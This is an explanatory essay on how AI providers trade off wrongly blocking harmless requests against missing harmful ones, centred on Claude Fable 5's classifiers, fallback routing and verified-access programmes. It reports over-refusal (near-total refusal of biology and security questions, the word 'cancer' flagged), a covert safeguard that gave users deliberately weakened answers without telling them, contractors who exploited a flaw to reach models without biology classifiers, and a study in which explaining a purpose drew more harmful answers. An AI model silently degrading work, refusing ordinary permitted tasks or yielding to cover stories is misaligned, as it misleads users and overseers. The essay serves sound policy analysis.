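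A wrong flag does little harm if the user gets a slightly worse answer from another model, but much more if it delays a vaccine or leaves a server unpatched during an attack. Users lose time, the public bears most of the risk from misuse, and the provider loses customers or its reputation. Anthropic defended its near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. A biologist could accept both arguments and still think that Anthropic gave too little weight to lost research.

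### What an accuracy report should state

Readers can compare two monitors only if the reports on both give:

- **The policy and the labels:** what the monitor should flag, who labelled the test items, and how often the labellers disagreed.
- **The unit:** whether the rates count messages, exchanges, sessions or users, and how much of the conversation the monitor sees.
- **Both error rates at one threshold:** recall and the false-positive rate, with the data used to set the threshold.
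- **The harmless test items:** where they came from and how closely they resemble misuse, with separate rates for specialist fields.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of harmful and harmless items, with confidence intervals. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety filter, also calculates precision from the pessimistic end of both intervals, so that zero observed false alarms don't turn into a promise of 100% precision.
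- **Precision at several stated prevalences:** these should include rates as low as the provider expects in live traffic. *SITO* uses 1%, 5% and 10%, which are probably much too high for weapons misuse.
- **The system tested:** whether the figures describe the monitor alone or include the model's own refusals.

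## What should a provider do when a request could be either harmless or harmful?

Besides answering or blocking an ambiguous request, a provider can give a partial answer, ask about the user's purpose, pass the request to a weaker model, answer now and review the account later, or ask for proof of identity. Most of these options reduce the harm from a wrong decision without making one less likely. Proof of identity gives the provider evidence that an attacker can't produce just by typing a claim, but requiring it also excludes honest people who can't supply it.

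### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker fallback

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent requests flagged by its classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic rerouted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and users got a notice each time.

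Anthropic argued that a weaker answer is a far better experience for the user than a refusal. How much weaker it is depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted for vetted users:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
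| Programs in which the model found a flaw and used it to write to memory, or did worse damage | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Steps completed towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |

A developer who only wants to confirm a known flaw therefore loses little from a wrong flag. Someone building an attack on Chrome loses about half of the stronger model's progress, even if they are a professional tester with permission to build it. Anthropic ran these tests without safeguards, so the figures don't include the effect of any further blocks on Opus 4.8 itself.

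In the Chrome test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. By then the stronger model could already have done useful preparation.

When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps automatically fall back to another model, but developers who reach Fable 5 through its API, the interface for other software, get a block by default. The response gives a reason, and developers can turn on the fallback or write their own. Until they do, one wrong flag can stop an automated job.

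The 5% figure is also a poor guide to what specialists experience. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives two higher rates from outside tests of the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

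In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and began sending flagged biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. A wrong flag disrupts a biologist's work less when the fallback model is better. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

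### Open refusals and hidden weaker answers

Users soon complained that the classifiers stopped harmless work. Besides Mike Famulare's "hello!", Noqta (2026) mentions the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who saw the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic had expected such errors. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, explained in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate science and security work could go to Opus 4.8.

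The angriest complaints were about a hidden safeguard. When users asked for help building frontier AI models, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics said a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling".

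The critics had a strong argument. Users know to look elsewhere after a refusal, but they may build on a bad answer and spend a week looking for the mistake. They also can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the provider loses one of its best ways of finding errors.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives. Shen and colleagues' test of TurnGate showed that feedback does help attackers. But outsiders can hardly check a claim of few false positives when the people affected don't know they were flagged.

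Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised, called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on biology and cybersecurity. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A visible fallback resolves most of the objection, because users can reject the weaker answer. It can still cause problems in research, where a switch halfway through an analysis mixes the work of two models. Artificial Analysis got a blended score for Fable 5, and Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises laboratories to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses. For research, an open refusal may be the better default, with the fallback as an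 option.

### What under-refusal can cost

Wrongly refusing a request can deprive scientists of valuable help, but the abilities that make a model valuable to them also make it dangerous to miss a harmful request. In one of Anthropic's tests, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

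Six teams are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result is relevant both to blocking harmless requests and to allowing harmful ones. A biologist whom the classifier wrongly blocks could lose weeks of work, while a weapons programme that it fails to block might no longer need to recruit a rare specialist. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model.

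Attackers can also do harm with weaker models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that attackers gain more from using AI to work faster, attack more targets and use fewer resources than from having it develop new exploits. Falling back to a weaker model such as Opus therefore limits an attacker's gain but does not remove it.

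Safeguards also fail when a provider doesn't run them. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, during about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in August. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers are meant to stop.

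The later search found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the company acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms in its February risk report, and it concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

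Published recall figures leave out harmful exchanges that the classifier never receives. If a classifier runs on only 90% of harmful exchanges and catches 95% of those, the provider catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the total. Lowering the classifier's threshold would not help catch the 10% it never receives.

### Options between allowing and blocking

Irregular lists five responses to a potentially harmful request: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it after some form of verification, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it. Monitoring after a refusal makes sense because the user may try again in other words. Partial answers, clarifying questions and weaker models give a provider further choices:

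| Response | What a harmless user gets | What a harmful user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | General help, but not the specialist detail | The same, and perhaps more by combining answers |
| Clarifying question | More help after explaining | More help after inventing an explanation |
| Weaker model | A less capable answer | The same less capable answer |
| Answer now, review later | Full help at once | Full help until the review catches up |
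| Verified access | Full help with a credential, little without | Little, unless they obtain a credential |

Irregular suggests matching the response to the difficulty and timing of the request. Explaining techniques taught in undergraduate courses adds little risk, because they are easy to find elsewhere. Expert techniques are harder to find, and most people who legitimately need them work for known organisations that can vouch for their staff, so verifying users makes more sense for these requests. A provider might also refuse to write an exploit for a flaw that became public this week but allow one for an old flaw that should already be fixed on most systems.

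**Safe partial answers.** OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older refusal training taught a model to decide whether to comply, largely from the apparent intent of the request. Safe completions instead judge the answer, rewarding the model for giving as much help as it safely can. In simplified form,

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how a certain virus escapes the immune system. A laboratory protocol might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and a textbook explanation 0.6 and 1. The model then learns to give the explanation, whether or not the user is honest.

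Partial answers suit students, who may need only the explanation. They are much less useful to a vaccine developer who needs the protocol, so over-refusal becomes milder for many users but remains a problem for specialists. A user can also combine several partial answers into something harmful, so the provider still needs a monitor that reads the whole conversation.

Irregular describes provisional access, in which a provider allows ambiguous requests and judges the user by the pattern of requests over time. Honest users aren't blocked at first, but a quick attacker can finish before the provider reviews the pattern.

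Review also requires records. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days so that it can find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives. Business customers must accept this too. Anthropic promises to log staff access, use the data only for safety and delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. On the contractor platforms, the setting that disabled blocking, the main safeguard, had also disabled the backup, which was the logging of flags.

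### Does it help when users explain themselves?

A clarifying question costs an honest user one extra message, and the answer may resolve the ambiguity. The study that Zheng and colleagues published in April 2026 tested the second half of that exchange, the explanation, in 5,970 simulated conversations based on 398 harmful-looking questions. In these results for five of the 14 models, "needs met" is the share of the harmless information the user needed that the model gave, and a harmful answer is one that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm:

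| Model | Needs met, first answer | Needs met, purpose stated at the start | Needs met, purpose explained later | Conversations with a harmful answer, first answer → whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 24.9% → 65.8% |
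| Qwen3-Next | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

All of the 14 models except DeepSeek met more of the user's needs when the user explained the purpose later than when the user stated it at the start. The models could therefore have provided most of the information missing from their first answers. The small advantage of explaining later may come only from the longer conversation.

The rise in harmful answers should be read with the same caution, because a whole conversation counted as harmful if it contained one harmful answer. For Qwen3-Next, the average score of the worst answer rose by 2.4 points in conversations with an explanation, but also by 1.8 points in conversations without one. For GPT-5.4, the increases were 1.3 and 0.7. Much of the increase that appears to come from clarification is therefore due to longer conversations.

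The increase in harmful answers differed greatly between models. By the end of the conversation, the share of the user's needs that Claude Haiku 4.5 met had risen by 30 percentage points, while the share of conversations with a harmful answer had risen by only 4 points. For Qwen3-Next, these shares rose by 45 and 56 points. A provider would have to test its own model before relying on clarification.

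Refusing at first does little good if the model complies once the user explains. Conversations that began with an answer that met none of the user's needs ended about as harmful, on average, as those that began with a helpful one (3.0 to 3.3 on the five-point scale).

Zheng and colleagues also compared the effects of different user messages. When users explained their purpose, the answer met 16.4 percentage points more of their needs than the same model's average answer. When users moved to a related, safer topic, it met 8.6 points more. When they complained about the refusal, it met 7.1 points less and was no safer.

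This helps honest users, but the main weakness of clarification is that the most effective message was also the easiest to fake. A change of topic is safer to reward because the provider doesn't have to take the user's word for anything.

By design, the models in the study also didn't ask users for an explanation; the simulated users followed a script. A model that asks "What is this for?" might get better information, or it might just prompt attackers to prepare a cover story.

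### What verified identity adds

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from this weakness. Safety systems that consider a user's situation usually infer it from the conversation, which the user controls. Wybitul would have them use evidence from outside, such as a confirmed job at a research institution. The system would work in three steps:

1. A classifier sorts the model's answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology.
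2. The system checks whether the user has the credential that the category requires.
3. If so, the user gets the answer. If not, the system stops and explains which credential is missing.

Users would need no credential to get everyday answers, and the model would refuse clearly harmful requests no matter who asked. When the classifier is unsure which category a request belongs to, the model would continue responding and the system would log the exchange for later review.

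The design also helps against requests split into harmless-looking parts. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to avoid those antibodies. The monitor wouldn't have to detect the larger plan, because each question on advanced virology would require the credential on its own. The drawback is that the student would also need the credential.

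The value of a credential depends on how much harder it is for attackers to get than for honest users:

new odds of harm = old odds × (share of harmful users with the evidence) / (share of harmless users with it)

Suppose one advanced virology request in 1,000 is harmful. If attackers and honest users are equally likely to type "this is for my research", the risk is still one in 1,000 when a user types it. But if 60% of honest users can get a credential and only 1% of attackers can, the risk among users with a credential falls to about one in 60,000, so the provider can answer almost everything they ask.

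Among users without a credential, however, the risk rises to about one in 400, because most honest users get verified and almost no attackers do. If a provider sets its threshold by weighing the harms of the two errors, it should be stricter with this group than before. The 40% of honest users who can't get verified are worse off than if the scheme didn't exist.

Wybitul's paper proposes an approach but doesn't test it with an experiment, and "will solve" in its title is too strong. A classifier can still put an answer in the wrong category. A credential also identifies somebody without showing what they intend, so it wouldn't have settled the cases in which Anthropic couldn't establish the purpose of working scientists. Credentials might make misuse riskier, though, since an attacker with a verified name is easier to trace.

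The check can also be weak, as it was at many of the vendors that supplied Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web reports that, in a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no classifiers blocking biological requests. A provider that lifts its safeguards for trusted users has to check the people and also control their accounts.

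### Who can get verified?

Providers already run trusted-access programmes. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, to vetted users. Liu, a user who applied, describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security work in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* and compares it to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which Liu had also enrolled. Anthropic's programme accepts individuals as well as organisations.

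Biologists have had a harder time getting access. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. It was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had just enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology, but the program was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs.

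Verification reduces users' privacy. An applicant may have to give a name, an employer and proof of both to the provider or an outside company. Wybitul's version would also log verified users' activity for audits. The provider could then connect a named scientist to every question they ask about an unpublished drug or an unpatched flaw, and a leak of those records could expose the work. An outside checker could reduce this risk by telling the provider only that a user qualifies, but the provider would then have to trust that company's checks.

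The rules can also exclude people who have done nothing suspicious. For high-risk topics, Wybitul proposes requiring an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. An independent security researcher, a retired virologist or a founder working alone may have neither. Scientists in poorer countries may work for institutions that the checking company doesn't recognise. These people would remain among the unverified users, whom the provider now has more reason to distrust.

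A separate access route for individuals would help, using identity checks and evidence of past work instead of an employer's endorsement. Irregular would also count a long record of defensive research on the provider's own service, but newcomers would have no such record and an attacker could buy an old account. Wybitul recommends publishing the requirements so that people can get the right credentials before they need them. An independent biologist can't prepare this way for an invitation-only programme.
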